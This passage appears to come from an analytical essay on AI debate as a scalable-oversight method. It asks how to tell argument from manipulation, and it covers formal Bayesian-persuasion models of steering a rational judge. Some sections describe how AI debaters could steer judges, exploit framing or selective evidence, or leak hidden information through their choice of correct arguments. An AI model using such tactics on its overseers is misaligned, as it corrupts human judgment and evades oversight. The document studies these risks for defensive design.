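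Carlsmith examines the same idea as a theory of value, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, the person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. The theory explains how people can be wrong about their own values. For example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew it was a robot that feels nothing. Betty is passionate about a cause, but she would drop it if she realized that she only wanted to impress a friend.

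The trouble is that reflection consists of influences. A person who reflects reads, imagines, listens to critics and revises, and any of these can change a mind well or badly. So the definition goes round in a circle:

- To find out whether an argument manipulates the judge, ask what the judge would think after ideal reflection.
- Reflection is ideal only if nothing manipulates the judge while it lasts.
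- To find out whether something manipulates the judge during reflection, one already needs the distinction between argument and manipulation.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. He ends up an egoist who regards the novel as a revelation if his ideal reflection includes reading it, and remains an altruist who regards it as brainwashing if not. Each version of him endorses the process that produced it, so asking his reflective self doesn't settle whether the reflection should include the novel.

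One possible test, which Carlsmith credits to a discussion with Carl Shulman, is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. An orator who could convince you of anything is a dubious influence. The test flags the compliment in the bridge debate, but it also casts doubt on people's love for their home towns, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. It also misses messages that manipulate people because of what they contain, as the novel might.

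### Better-informed advisers

Giving the judge more information seems to avoid the circle, because it doesn't require anyone to approve or disapprove of particular influences. Philosophers often imagine an ideal adviser, a fully informed version of a person who advises the actual one. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that nobody could be fully informed in the way this requires. To compare possible lives, the adviser would have to know what living each one is like. But appreciating some lives takes particular traits and concerns, which may prevent someone from appreciating others. Even if an adviser could know them all, it would be unclear why the actual person should defer to someone so different.

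Carlsmith raises a similar worry by imagining advice from a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. This adviser wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. He compares their value loosely to happiness and to abstract jazz, but admits that he can't explain it. He calls a world of happy puppies a terrible mistake. Full information was supposed to settle whether he has seen something precious or become an alien with odd tastes, but he already has it and the question remains open.

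Enoch (2005) questions why subjectivists should idealize at all. If a person's attitudes create value, it is unclear why informed attitudes should have more authority than uninformed ones. Enoch compares this to a watch. People put fresh batteries in a watch because they want it to show a time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dying battery could never make the watch wrong. Some subjectivists reply that what matters is a person's attitude to an option as it really is, and that information gives the person an accurate picture of it. This reply works well for Alfred and his robot, but less well for the egoistic novel, because the reader has no false picture to correct.

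Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the procedure and finds problems with all of them. Designers could specify it without reference to the person's attitudes, for instance as full information, but this raises the problem of the galaxy-sized adviser. They could rely on the person's actual views about which influences to trust, but those views may be confused or in conflict. Or they could use the views the person would hold after idealization, but identifying those views already requires an idealization procedure. Carlsmith's own view is that people can choose to treat various hypothetical selves as authoritative to different degrees, and that none of those selves is the true standard until someone makes that choice.

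Designers of debate can therefore still use ideal reflection, but they can't treat it as neutral. When they pick a procedure, such as a month of reading, a panel of critics and a ban on certain drugs, they help determine what the judge will end up valuing.

### The same arguments in a different order

Even a procedure that presents every argument can leave the result undetermined. The following invented example adapts a commenter's example about how much cats and dogs matter morally, from the discussion of Byrnes's post.

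Suppose a resident is deciding whether parents' attachment to their own children should count in public decisions. The resident's opinion is a number, where 0 means undecided, positive numbers favour counting attachment, and negative numbers favour treating everyone alike. The only argument for counting it is that people who set aside love for their own children lose something worth protecting, and the only argument against is that other people's children cross the bridge too. The resident's opinion hardens while listening, so whichever argument comes first moves it by 1/2 and the other moves it by only 1/4. Hearing an argument again has no effect.

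| Order | After the first argument | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment, then equality | +1/2 | +1/4 |
| Equality, then attachment | −1/2 | −1/4 |

Both versions of the resident have heard everything and have stopped changing their minds. Each can sincerely report having considered the other argument and found it weaker. If the effects of new arguments continue to halve, any number of them will together move the resident by less than 1/2, so the opening argument still determines which side the resident ends up on.

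On a factual question, a judge's conclusion should not depend on the order of the evidence. The order in which a judge reads two measurements of a girder is usually not evidence about the girder, and correct probabilistic reasoning gives the same result either way. Order dependence is harder to call a fault in someone forming values, because people normally interpret new moral arguments in light of commitments they already have, and it isn't obvious that they should stop.

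Designers could detect the effect by running the debate in both orders. If the verdicts differ, the order mattered, but the designers still don't know which verdict to keep. Averaging the verdicts is a natural answer, and the commenter describes a more elaborate version, attributing it to the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. Roughly, an AI system takes an action only if the person's possible future selves, taken together, would approve, including the selves from futures in which it acted differently. Suppose an advertisement could persuade anyone who saw it to want a world full of paperclips. Most of the future selves never saw it and would be horrified by that world, so the system doesn't show it.

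In the resident's case, averaging over the two orders gives 0, which seems fair, but the average changes if someone splits the attachment argument into two points, each with the full effect of its place in the order. The average over the three possible orders is then about +0.29, although the resident has learned nothing new, so averaging requires a rule for what counts as one argument. The commenter acknowledges that the proposal depends on the probability assigned to each path and on how the selves are combined, and expects it to fail for extremely capable systems if people only ever defer to future humans. Another commenter, who also favours combining many paths, accepts that values determine which paths should contribute.

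### Whether manipulation has a precise definition

Byrnes considers ways to define manipulation other than by reflection, looking for what the researcher John Wentworth calls a True Name, a definition exact enough to hold up when a powerful system searches for loopholes. He currently guesses that manipulation has no True Name, or none that would help in practice.

Byrnes's explanation starts with intuitions about free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. This treats a will as having no causes of its own, but everyone's desires have causes, including the ones they are proudest of. A system that could predict exactly how each possible conversation would change someone would have trouble finding the changes that came purely from that person. He also thinks people tend to call influence "counsel"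 when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

The researcher Max Harms offers one candidate, which compares what a person values after the AI acts with what they would have valued if it had done nothing. As a stopgap, Harms would penalize any difference. He admits that this would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objects that plain facts change what people want. Harms answers in the comments that the penalty should cover only what people value for its own sake. The AI may say that a shop is closed, which changes the listener's plans, but it shouldn't tell intense stories about pigs suffering that change how much the listener cares about pigs. Byrnes then concedes that his objection might be overstated.

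This distinction would help in factual debates, where nobody needs to change the judge's ultimate values. But it is hard to reconcile with McKenna's view that people who change their minds after watching a film about factory farms may be responding to good reasons. To choose between Harms's rule and McKenna's view, a designer would need to decide whether caring more about pigs is an improvement in understanding or an unwanted change in values, and further facts about pigs might not settle that.

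Another candidate is a system that provides information without aiming at any particular conclusion. Byrnes thinks it would explain things badly, because a good teacher notices confusion and works to clear it up. One commenter suggests a compromise in which the system tries to make people fully understand the evidence but not to affect what they conclude. Ordinary debate rules this out, since the debaters' reward depends on the conclusion. Designers could also reward understanding, for instance by asking the judge to restate both sides, but they would have to keep the reward for winning from outweighing the reward for understanding.

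In a reply to Byrnes, Wentworth argues that a precise concept of manipulation must exist. Capable minds solve problems by breaking them into smaller ones, he says, and if the part working on one subproblem could take over the other parts for its own purposes, the whole would never finish anything complicated. He concludes that any very capable AI must have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating one another, and that different systems might arrive at the same way. Byrnes answers that human minds may just keep track of the larger goal while working on a smaller one. Wentworth calls his own argument frustratingly non-constructive. Even if it is right, a debate designer would still not know what the concept is.

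Abram Demski, another researcher, prefers to ask whether a change of mind is "legitimate". He starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should normally trust their own future opinions, except when they expect, for example, to forget things, get drunk or have someone make them doubt what is real. Many people refuse heroin because they don't trust the desire for more that they know it would give them. Demski finds this a more useful concept than "manipulation", but he expects legitimacy to be complex in the same way that human values are. If so, a complete definition of the judge would be about as hard to write as a definition of those values.

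Byrnes has a harder task than a debate designer. He wants a goal to build into a future AI with brain-like motivations, and he declines to comment on language models. A debate judge needs a way to assess statements about a fixed question, with an opponent looking for violations. His pessimism still applies to debate in one respect, because debate training also searches for whatever wins, and a vague boundary between argument and manipulation leaves more manipulative strategies for it to find.

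### Philosophy as a debate without an end

Judges could apply a boundary between argument and manipulation more reliably if they knew what good reasoning about values looks like. Metaphilosophy studies what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes philosophy as a slow, general method that people use on questions that lack an established one. A proof can settle a dispute in mathematics, but perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument can settle every dispute in philosophy. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may revise its answer indefinitely and never signals that it has finished, so even if the answer eventually becomes right and stays right, an observer never knows that it has. Ideal reflection has the same problem, since nobody can say at what point to take the judge's verdict.

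Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas, evaluating them, and being changed by them in ways that affect how one does the first two. One could train a model only on evaluation and then search for the arguments it rates highest, which is close to what happens in debate before a learned judge. Dai thinks this might work but sees no grounds for confidence, because the search would leave out the other two activities. Good new ideas are rare, so a model would have few examples to learn from, and the changes inside a thinker are hidden. The resident's hardening opinion is a simple case of such a change, and a model trained only on final verdicts could easily miss it.

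A commenter on Dai's essay is more hopeful and suggests that researchers could build many models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with one another and with groups of people reasoning in protected conditions. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could take actions that were acceptable according to most of the models. Dai replies that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody has thought to test. The research organization Forethought has discussed on its podcast the related question of whether people could even recognize an AI that was better at philosophy than they are.

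Dai has since argued that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades. This claim is too strong for the easy cases, since a judge doesn't need a theory of philosophy to see that a compliment isn't evidence about a girder. It is more plausible when a system that has learned which arguments people accept makes a subtle new moral argument, because the judge may have no experience to fall back on.

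### The exchange with UK AISI

Dai raised this problem with UK AISI's researchers when they published their sketch, which assumes good human input. Dai argued that a debate could raise questions unlike any the judges had considered, and that they would then give confused answers or need a lot of time. Dai added that people sometimes accept bad philosophical ideas and then resist correction, and doubted that human philosophy could withstand much deliberate pressure.

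Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors and a co-author of the sketch, broadly agreed with the concerns but was more optimistic about working with imperfect theories. Newtonian physics, for example, is wrong but useful over a large, well-tested range. Dai asked what would happen if a debate system relied on Newtonian physics to answer every physics question while adversaries looked for its errors. Irving replied that debaters may find it easier to show where a theory's tested range ends than to explain the better theory that replaces it. The system could then decline questions outside that range. This would make it less capable, and Irving accepted that the loss is tolerable only if success in the world doesn't depend on having the perfect theory.

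Another participant proposed separating questions whose true answer takes a lot of work to find from questions that have no true answer. Questions of the first kind arise in engineering as much as in philosophy, so a good debate method should handle them whatever the subject. The participant placed ethics in the second group, where people can only weigh their intuitions and decide. Choosing a bad way to deliberate might waste most of the future's value, but on this view that is a separate problem from making debate work.

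The distinction explains the purpose of definitions by reflection. They are meant to replace a question that has no true answer with the question of what the judge would eventually think, which has an answer, though one that is hard to find. Path dependence could undermine this, because there may be no single conclusion that the judge would eventually reach.

Setting ethics aside as a separate problem also has a drawback. If a question has no true answer, a guarantee that debate finds the truth doesn't apply to it, but debate would still produce a verdict and training would still reward whichever argument won. Many real questions, such as whether to close a bridge, are partly factual and partly ethical.

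### Agreement about how to reason

A designer can write some rules for judges without first solving ethics. People with very different values share many standards for handling evidence, such as ignoring praise and counting the same evidence only once. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca draw a related distinction between facts, which speakers present as something every reasonable person should accept, and particular values and their rankings, which hold for particular audiences. A theory of rational influence confined to shared standards would be much shorter than a theory of what people want.

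This reply defeats the claim that designers must specify all human values before they can define a judge, but it assumes that the shared standards cover enough of the debate. In the bridge case, they don't settle how much weight to give the daughter or how sure the judge should be before voting to close the bridge. The second question depends on whether it is worse to close a sound bridge or to leave a dangerous one open, so even a judge who reads the evidence perfectly needs some values to reach a decision.

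### Keeping values out of the question

Designers could avoid cases like the daughter example by debating only factual questions. UK AISI's sketch takes this approach for an AI system that helps with research inside an AI company. It includes conceptual and empirical questions but excludes those that involve value judgments. The researchers expect moral and emotional bias to be less common on the questions it includes, but they still expect cognitive biases and faulty reasoning.

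The bridge question can be narrowed in the same way. The city could decide in advance to close the bridge if the chance of failure within ten years exceeds 1%. The debaters would then argue only about that chance, and the judge's standard would be whether the estimate is accurate. But the 1% threshold is a value judgment, which officials or voters must make because it is no longer decided through debate.

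The restriction also depends on people recognizing which questions involve values. In the sketch, one copy of the system helps staff to prioritize research directions, and a check on finished papers might include whether they are informative. These may be nearly factual questions when the goal is agreed, but without an agreed goal, deciding which research comes first is partly a decision about what matters. Even when a question is factual, the judge may not be competent to answer it. UK AISI's researchers suggest comparing judges' verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but they caution that success there may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* similarly warns that results from debate experiments may hold only where ground truth is available.

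Even so, this is the cleanest way around the argument. It gives up debate's original aim of helping people with goals they can't write down, but what is left could still be very useful.

### Learning the boundary from cases

People often recognize manipulation without being able to define it. Designers could collect thousands of debate moves, ask people to mark the ones that are out of bounds, and train a model to predict their answers. Byrnes describes this kind of approach as giving up on a True Name in favour of human judgment. One commenter recommends something similar for AI assistants, where the user would tell the assistant not to do anything the user would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. For example, an assistant fond of pink ponies would have to announce that it planned to keep mentioning how wonderful they are, and the user could forbid it.

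Another commenter doubts this, arguing that a capable system that still wanted ponies would look for effective ways to influence the user that the user would not consider manipulation during the conversation. It might steer the user away from asking the revealing question. The first commenter replies that this shouldn't happen if the system truly wants to follow the instruction. Designers can't assume that in debate, because if training gives the debaters any goal, it is to win.

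Debate has a safeguard that the pony case lacks, because the people who mark the examples need not be the people whose votes are at stake. They can work calmly, see both sides, and have no personal stake in the outcome. The method still assumes that their judgments are sound and that new debates will resemble the marked examples. Byrnes also worries that an AI could gradually shift the culture that shapes those judgments. A fixed set of examples would resist such a shift, but it would also preserve the markers' mistakes.

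Learning from cases doesn't remove values from the definition either. When people mark the remark about the daughter as acceptable or unacceptable, they express a view about partiality, so training on their answers specifies a small part of their values by example. That may be reasonable, provided the designers decide whose answers to use and how to treat disagreement.

### A line that is good enough

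The last reply is that a definition can be useful without being exact. One commenter on Byrnes's post accepts that there is no sharp line between helping people and manipulating them, but thinks human judgment calls could still lead to a future people like a great deal. Courts and regulators already work with rough lines like this, and some debate protocols are meant to tolerate a limited number of errors by the judge.

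A rough line between argument and manipulation works best when debaters don't seek out the unclear cases. A judge who misclassifies one move in fifty may then do little harm. But in training, a debater that gains from a misclassified move will make more moves like it. The good-enough reply therefore assumes that the opponent exposes most of these moves, or that designers find them and revise the rules faster than the debaters find new ones. It also assumes that the remaining errors are small. In the bridge debate, letting through a slightly alarming photograph might lead the judge to overestimate the risk by a percentage point, but a wrong rule about the daughter could make the decision wrong every time.

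## Formal models in which a perfectly rational judge is still steered

We can use probability theory to define the ideal judge without listing good reasons or asking what anyone would endorse after reflection. The judge starts with a probability for each possible answer and revises it by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A debater is about as likely to praise the judge whether the bridge is sound or crumbling, so this judge ignores praise. The 3% framing makes no difference either. Safety, fairness and daughters don't appear in the rule, so the definition seems free of values.

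Economists have studied how far an interested party can steer a judge of this kind, and the answer is quite far.

### The prosecutor's investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She regards the two errors as equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both start out believing this probability is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

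An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with one that always reports "guilty" when the defendant is guilty and sometimes reports "guilty" when the defendant is innocent. Call the probability of that second event q. After a "guilty" report, the judge's probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7q is no more than 0.3, so q can be at most 3/7. The prosecutor chooses 3/7, and an innocent defendant gets an "innocent" report with probability 4/7. The judge therefore sees a "guilty" report, and convicts, with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, although she knew from the start that 70 were innocent.

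The judge makes no error at any step. She correctly believes that a defendant with a "guilty" report has a 0.5 chance of being guilty and that one with an "innocent" report is certainly innocent. Her average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this equality is the only limit Bayes' rule places on how her beliefs can be distributed. The prosecutor gains because she convicts once her belief in guilt reaches 0.5. He raises her belief to exactly that level as often as he can and lets it drop to zero the rest of the time, when she would have acquitted anyway.

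The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. Without it she would acquit everyone and be right about 70 defendants in 100, and with it she is still right about 70, of whom 30 are guilty and 40 innocent.

Most philosophical accounts of manipulation give little reason to object to the prosecutor's conduct. He hides nothing, says nothing false, frightens nobody and leaves the judge with no mistaken belief. Breakey's complaint about withheld evidence doesn't apply either, since the prosecutor reports everything he finds. If he has done something wrong, it was in choosing what to investigate, and inspecting the judge's reasoning would not reveal it.

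The judge could protect herself by announcing that she will acquit unless the investigation is as informative as possible. The prosecutor would then prefer a full investigation, which yields 30 convictions, to getting no convictions. But if he lowered q only slightly, a "guilty" report would make guilt a little more likely than not, and to keep her word she would have to acquit someone she thought was probably guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge cannot commit to doing that. Designers of a debate can make such commitments because they write the rules beforehand, but they can't derive those rules from Bayes' rule.

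### What an opponent adds

The prosecutor has no opponent, but AI debate relies on one. Suppose a defence lawyer can also commission any investigation. If the prosecutor's report leaves the judge thinking guilt is 50% likely, she would convict. The lawyer would rather reveal the truth, because half of these defendants would then go free. If she thinks guilt is 20% likely, she would acquit, and the prosecutor would rather reveal the truth, because one in five would then be convicted. Whenever the judge is uncertain, one side wants to reveal more, so the only stable outcome is that she learns the truth.

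Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, prove a general version. With two or more senders (the parties supplying information), full revelation is always an equilibrium, but trivially so, because once one sender reveals everything, nothing the others do makes any difference. It is the only equilibrium when two senders have exactly opposed interests and a technical condition holds (roughly, that the judge's uncertainty between any two possible states matters to the senders). Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, reach a similar result when the errors in each side's investigation are independent. They also find that a judge with a limited set of options will almost always learn enough to choose the best one, though not necessarily the full truth.

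This is strong formal support for debate. The debaters' interests are exactly opposed, and nobody had to define a misleading investigation.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines how sophisticated and well informed a judge must be when interested parties supply information that the judge can verify. A sophisticated judge who knows the relevant issues and what the parties want may not need competition between them, because the judge can draw conclusions from what a party withholds. For example, a seller who refuses to show audited accounts probably has something to hide. Competition does not generally make up for a judge's lack of sophistication or information, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

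### Where competition falls short

Gentzkow and Kamenica's result depends on several strong assumptions. It assumes that evidence costs nothing to produce, that every sender can run any investigation, and that no sender has private information when choosing one. It also assumes that the judge can process everything without effort, so useless messages from one sender can't distract the judge from another's information. This last assumption is the most doubtful for the bridge debate, where thirty selected facts could use up a resident's attention.

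The second assumption fails when each side can prove things only about its own case. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working well exceeds 50%. Each company can reveal everything about its own drug or nothing, and the table gives the resulting market shares.

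| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, both would reveal information about their drugs. If each could also test its rival's drug, full revelation would be an equilibrium.

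The example doesn't carry over to debate directly, because both companies can gain at once, while debate is zero-sum. But Ravindran and Cui show that even fully opposed senders can leave the judge with less information when they can choose from only a very limited set of investigations. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals who compete for a single customer and each disclose information only about their own proposal. They disclose more as their number grows, but a debate has only two sides, and each rival reaches full disclosure only in the limit of infinitely many.

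If providing evidence lowers a party's payoff, each party may leave it to someone else. Where senders take turns, as debaters do, Gentzkow and Kamenica note that everyone may stay quiet because any disclosure would provoke a damaging reply. In *Essays on Communication in Game Theory*, Honryo models a sender who reveals hard evidence one piece at a time. Each piece lowers the sender's payoff and each delay lowers the decision-maker's, so the sender has to choose when to give up and the decision-maker has to choose when to stop listening.

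A judge might respond by distrusting one-sided cases, but if judges reward candour, debaters will learn to concede points that barely weaken their case. *Strategic Argumentation*, which models experts who can select evidence but not lie, starts from the observation that biased experts often volunteer something unfavourable. One advertisement for the database software dBase IV admitted that the program cost more and handled errors worse than its competitors.

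Selection can also help the audience. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) model firms and campaigners who use personal data to decide what to tell each person, and find that both the persuaders and their audience can benefit. The result depends partly on competition and partly on whether people are wary of the practice. In a short debate somebody has to choose which facts to mention, and a resident may be better off hearing the ones that matter most to them.

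### Debates before an ideal Bayesian judge

Kovařík and Carey study the same problems in a model built for AI debate. In their "feature debate", the world is a long list of features, and the question is about a quantity that depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, for N turns each. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie, because the opponent would point out a lie and the judge could check it. The judge knows the probability of every possible world, updates without error, and favours the answer closer to the resulting estimate.

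If the answer depends on at most N features, debate leads to the truth, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. With one more feature, the truth is no longer guaranteed, and for some questions the error can be as large as the scale allows.

One reason is that the true side may have more to prove. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 20 of its joints are sound, and the judge considers each joint independently as likely to be sound as faulty. All 20 are in fact sound. Each debater has ten turns and makes only true statements. The honest one shows the judge ten sound joints, while the other describes the paint, which is irrelevant to safety. Ten joints remain unknown, so the judge correctly calculates the chance that the bridge is safe as (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

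However, if any joint were faulty, the opponent would have shown it and won immediately, so the talk about paint is excellent evidence that the bridge is safe. Kovařík and Carey's judge misses this evidence by treating the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. A judge who also reasoned about the selection would get this case right, but would need to be confident that the opponent knew the condition of every joint and was playing to win. Both judges follow Bayes' rule but hold different beliefs about the debaters, and we can't tell from the rule alone which judge is the ideal.

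Other questions make the judge's belief swing back and forth. If the question is whether the number of faulty joints is odd, each fault revealed reverses the answer. A judge who expects no more faults will confidently change sides each time, so the last speaker wins. A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, such as an inspector's lapsed licence that was renewed the next day. The honest side must use a turn to explain the solution, or several turns if the explanation takes several facts.

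When arguments are independent pieces of evidence, the judge can add up their strengths, so the error from a short debate is easy to calculate. Strength can be measured in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. For example, starting from even odds, one side might have only five arguments, worth two bits each, and the other thirty, worth one bit each. If each side gets five turns, the judge hears ten bits against five and ends up at 32 to 1 for the first side. The complete evidence favours the second side by 20 bits, or about a million to one.

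Kovařík and Carey suggest checking a debate by swapping the order of the debaters. If this changes their rewards significantly, the debate is probably far from reaching the truth. The check would catch the problem in the question about odd numbers but not in the example with the 20 joints, where the judge reaches the same wrong conclusion in either order.

They leave imperfect judges for later research. The simplest such judge updates correctly from a mistaken starting belief, and they warn that worst-case failures for an ideal judge might become normal for a biased one. Their model also doesn't cover manipulation, a term they use broadly to include exploiting a "bug" in the human judge, bribery and coercion. They point out that even empty bribes and threats work if the judge believes them. One possible remedy is a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly. They concede that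 this may be harder to judge than the original question, and its judge would also need some idea of what fair argument is.

### Supplying the interpretation

Debaters can also tell the judge how to interpret the evidence without changing it. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) analyse persuaders who offer models that specify how likely the observed data would be under each possible state of the world. The judge adopts the model that best explains the data given the judge's prior beliefs, then uses it to update those beliefs by Bayes' rule.

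In an invented example, the judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the bridge is failing. Five annual inspections show that the crack did not grow in the first three years and grew in the last two. In truth, all five years count equally, and in each year the crack grows with probability 0.6 if the bridge is failing and 0.2 if it is sound. The debater for closure says that only the last two years count, because no crack could have grown before a new lorry route opened. The opponent says that a change of instrument produced exactly this pattern of readings, whatever the condition of the bridge.

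| Interpretation | Probability it gives to the data | Chance that the bridge is failing |
|---|---|---|
| True: all five years count | 0.02 | 33% |
| For closure: only the last two years count | 0.14 | 79% |
| Against closure: the instrument explains everything | 1 | 30% |

The story about lorries fits the data over six times better than the true explanation because it was made to fit. A judge who hears both adopts the story and becomes much too worried. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019, working paper) remark that a wrong model often beats the true one for this reason.

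Competition helps less here than it did with the prosecutor. The opponent's story wins because it fits the data perfectly, but a story under which the data were bound to occur gives the judge no reason to update. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competing persuaders tend to neutralize the data in this way. In the example, the judge's original belief happens to be close to the right answer. But if the crack had grown in all five years, a correct reading would put the chance of failure at 99%, and a similar story about the instrument would still return the judge's estimate to 30%.

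This judge is arguably not fully rational, because a thorough Bayesian would have a prior probability for each interpretation and would give convenient ones a low prior. But the judge would need those priors before hearing the debate, even for interpretations that nobody had thought of yet.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Online Appendix* comes close to formally separating informing from misleading. It divides persuasion into an information component, which is what the judge would gain by replacing their default interpretation with the true one, and a framing component, which is the further change from replacing the true interpretation with the persuader's. The split is precise, but calculating it requires knowing the true interpretation, so it is more useful in experiments with known answers than in real debates.

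### Extra information alongside a correct verdict

The failures so far all involve wrong or poorly informed verdicts. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider how a debater can influence the judge in other ways while the verdict stays right. They separate a debater's task objective, such as winning, from its latent objective, which is any other effect it aims to have on the judge. If several arguments would win, the debater can choose the one whose side effects best serve its latent objective. In their example, which also involves a bridge, a debater proves that the bridge is unsafe using evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody had asked about the cause.

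They illustrate the idea with a program that must find any one marked entry in a long list. One half of the list contains three times as many marked entries as the other. A program that searches at random always returns a correct entry, and three times out of four that entry comes from the half with more marked entries, so a correct answer is also evidence of which half has more. If the program deliberately searched one half more often, it could send a message through its choice of correct answers.

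The paper's main results concern a protocol in which one debater reports the probability of each step in a long computation and a cross-examiner may challenge any report. The judge then checks only the disputed step. The protocol allows small errors because they are unavoidable, so the debater can shift every report up or down by a small amount, Δ, depending on a hidden fact. If Δ is small enough, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the computation warrants. But the information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact still grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until nothing is left to reveal. The paper's discussion gives the growth as Δ times the number of rounds, but the theorem supports only the slower Δ² rate.

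When an error in a single step of a computation has only a modest effect on the result, the permitted shift is below 1/2,400, so Δ² times the number of rounds reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The protocol is meant for very long computations, but the theorem gives little reason to worry about this channel in a debate of twenty turns. Debaters using ordinary language have far more freedom in choosing their words, and the model doesn't measure that freedom.

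Holland and colleagues also measure what an observer could learn from the transcript, whether or not the judge notices it. The leaked information about the hidden fact is true, so a leak is not necessarily manipulation. The city may even be glad to learn about the neglected maintenance. The danger is that the debater chooses what else the judge comes to believe, and the opponent has no reason to contest it if it doesn't affect who wins. The same resident might later have to judge who should pay for the repairs.

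A partial remedy is to let the cross-examiner challenge a run of reports that all lean the same way. With a long enough run, an unshifted debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a detectable shift wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more checking, and shifts below the threshold remain possible. A debater that alternated its shifts in a pattern known to the reader would probably also escape detection, because the shifts would average out to zero.

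### What Bayes' rule leaves open

A judge can use Bayes' rule to update its probabilities, but it needs some probabilities to start from. Kovařík and Carey's ideal judge starts from the true probability of every possible world, which designers cannot give to a real judge. Mistaken starting beliefs also create opportunities for persuasion. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who can run a public trial of a policy to make a bureaucrat work harder on it. In their example, if the politician and bureaucrat start with the same beliefs, no trial increases the bureaucrat's effort on average. But a politician who thinks the bureaucrat is too pessimistic can expect honest evidence to make the bureaucrat more optimistic, and can choose the trial with the largest expected effect.

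The rule also doesn't determine which interpretations to consider or who may choose the evidence. Designers could add their own rules, such as giving less credit to explanations that a debater devised after seeing the data, or letting each side request tests of the other's claims. Such rules are a modest normative theory of rational influence that people with different values can share.

How often a persuader can succeed also depends on the judge's threshold for acting, which depends on her values. The prosecutor's best conviction rate is the prior probability of guilt divided by the judge's threshold, which is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A judge who thinks convicting an innocent person is nine times worse than acquitting a guilty one would convict only if the probability of guilt were at least 0.9. The prosecutor would then have to design a more accurate investigation, and his conviction rate would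 fall to 33%. The judge's values therefore affect both the evidence she sees and what she does with it.

The effect is reversed for the bridge. Suppose the bridge has a 3% chance of failure, and a debater arguing for closure designs the inspection without an opponent. If the judge considers a needless closure as bad as a collapse, the judge closes the bridge only when the chance of failure is at least 50%, and the debater can get it closed at most 6% of the time. If the judge considers a collapse nine times worse, that threshold drops to 10%, and the debater can get the bridge closed up to 30% of the time.

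## Debate rules that tolerate a flawed judge

Designers could avoid defining manipulation if flattery, fear and framing matter only because they lead the judge to wrong answers. They could then treat these tactics as sources of error, like tiredness or carelessness, and write rules that still work when the judge makes a limited number of mistakes, whatever the cause. Most work on such rules consists of theorems about an abstract judge.

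### The human as an oracle

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) represent human judgment as an oracle, which in computer science is a black box that answers a certain kind of question in one step. The question under debate becomes a long procedure that consults the oracle whenever a step calls for judgment. One debater reports a probability for each step, and the other may challenge it. Holland and colleagues later examined this protocol.

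One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. When the first debater drops a study, it must state how likely a human is to call that study flawed, say 75%. If the second debater challenges this figure, human raters judge that one study, and the first debater wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the review, provided that small shifts in people's answers cannot add up to a large shift in the conclusion.

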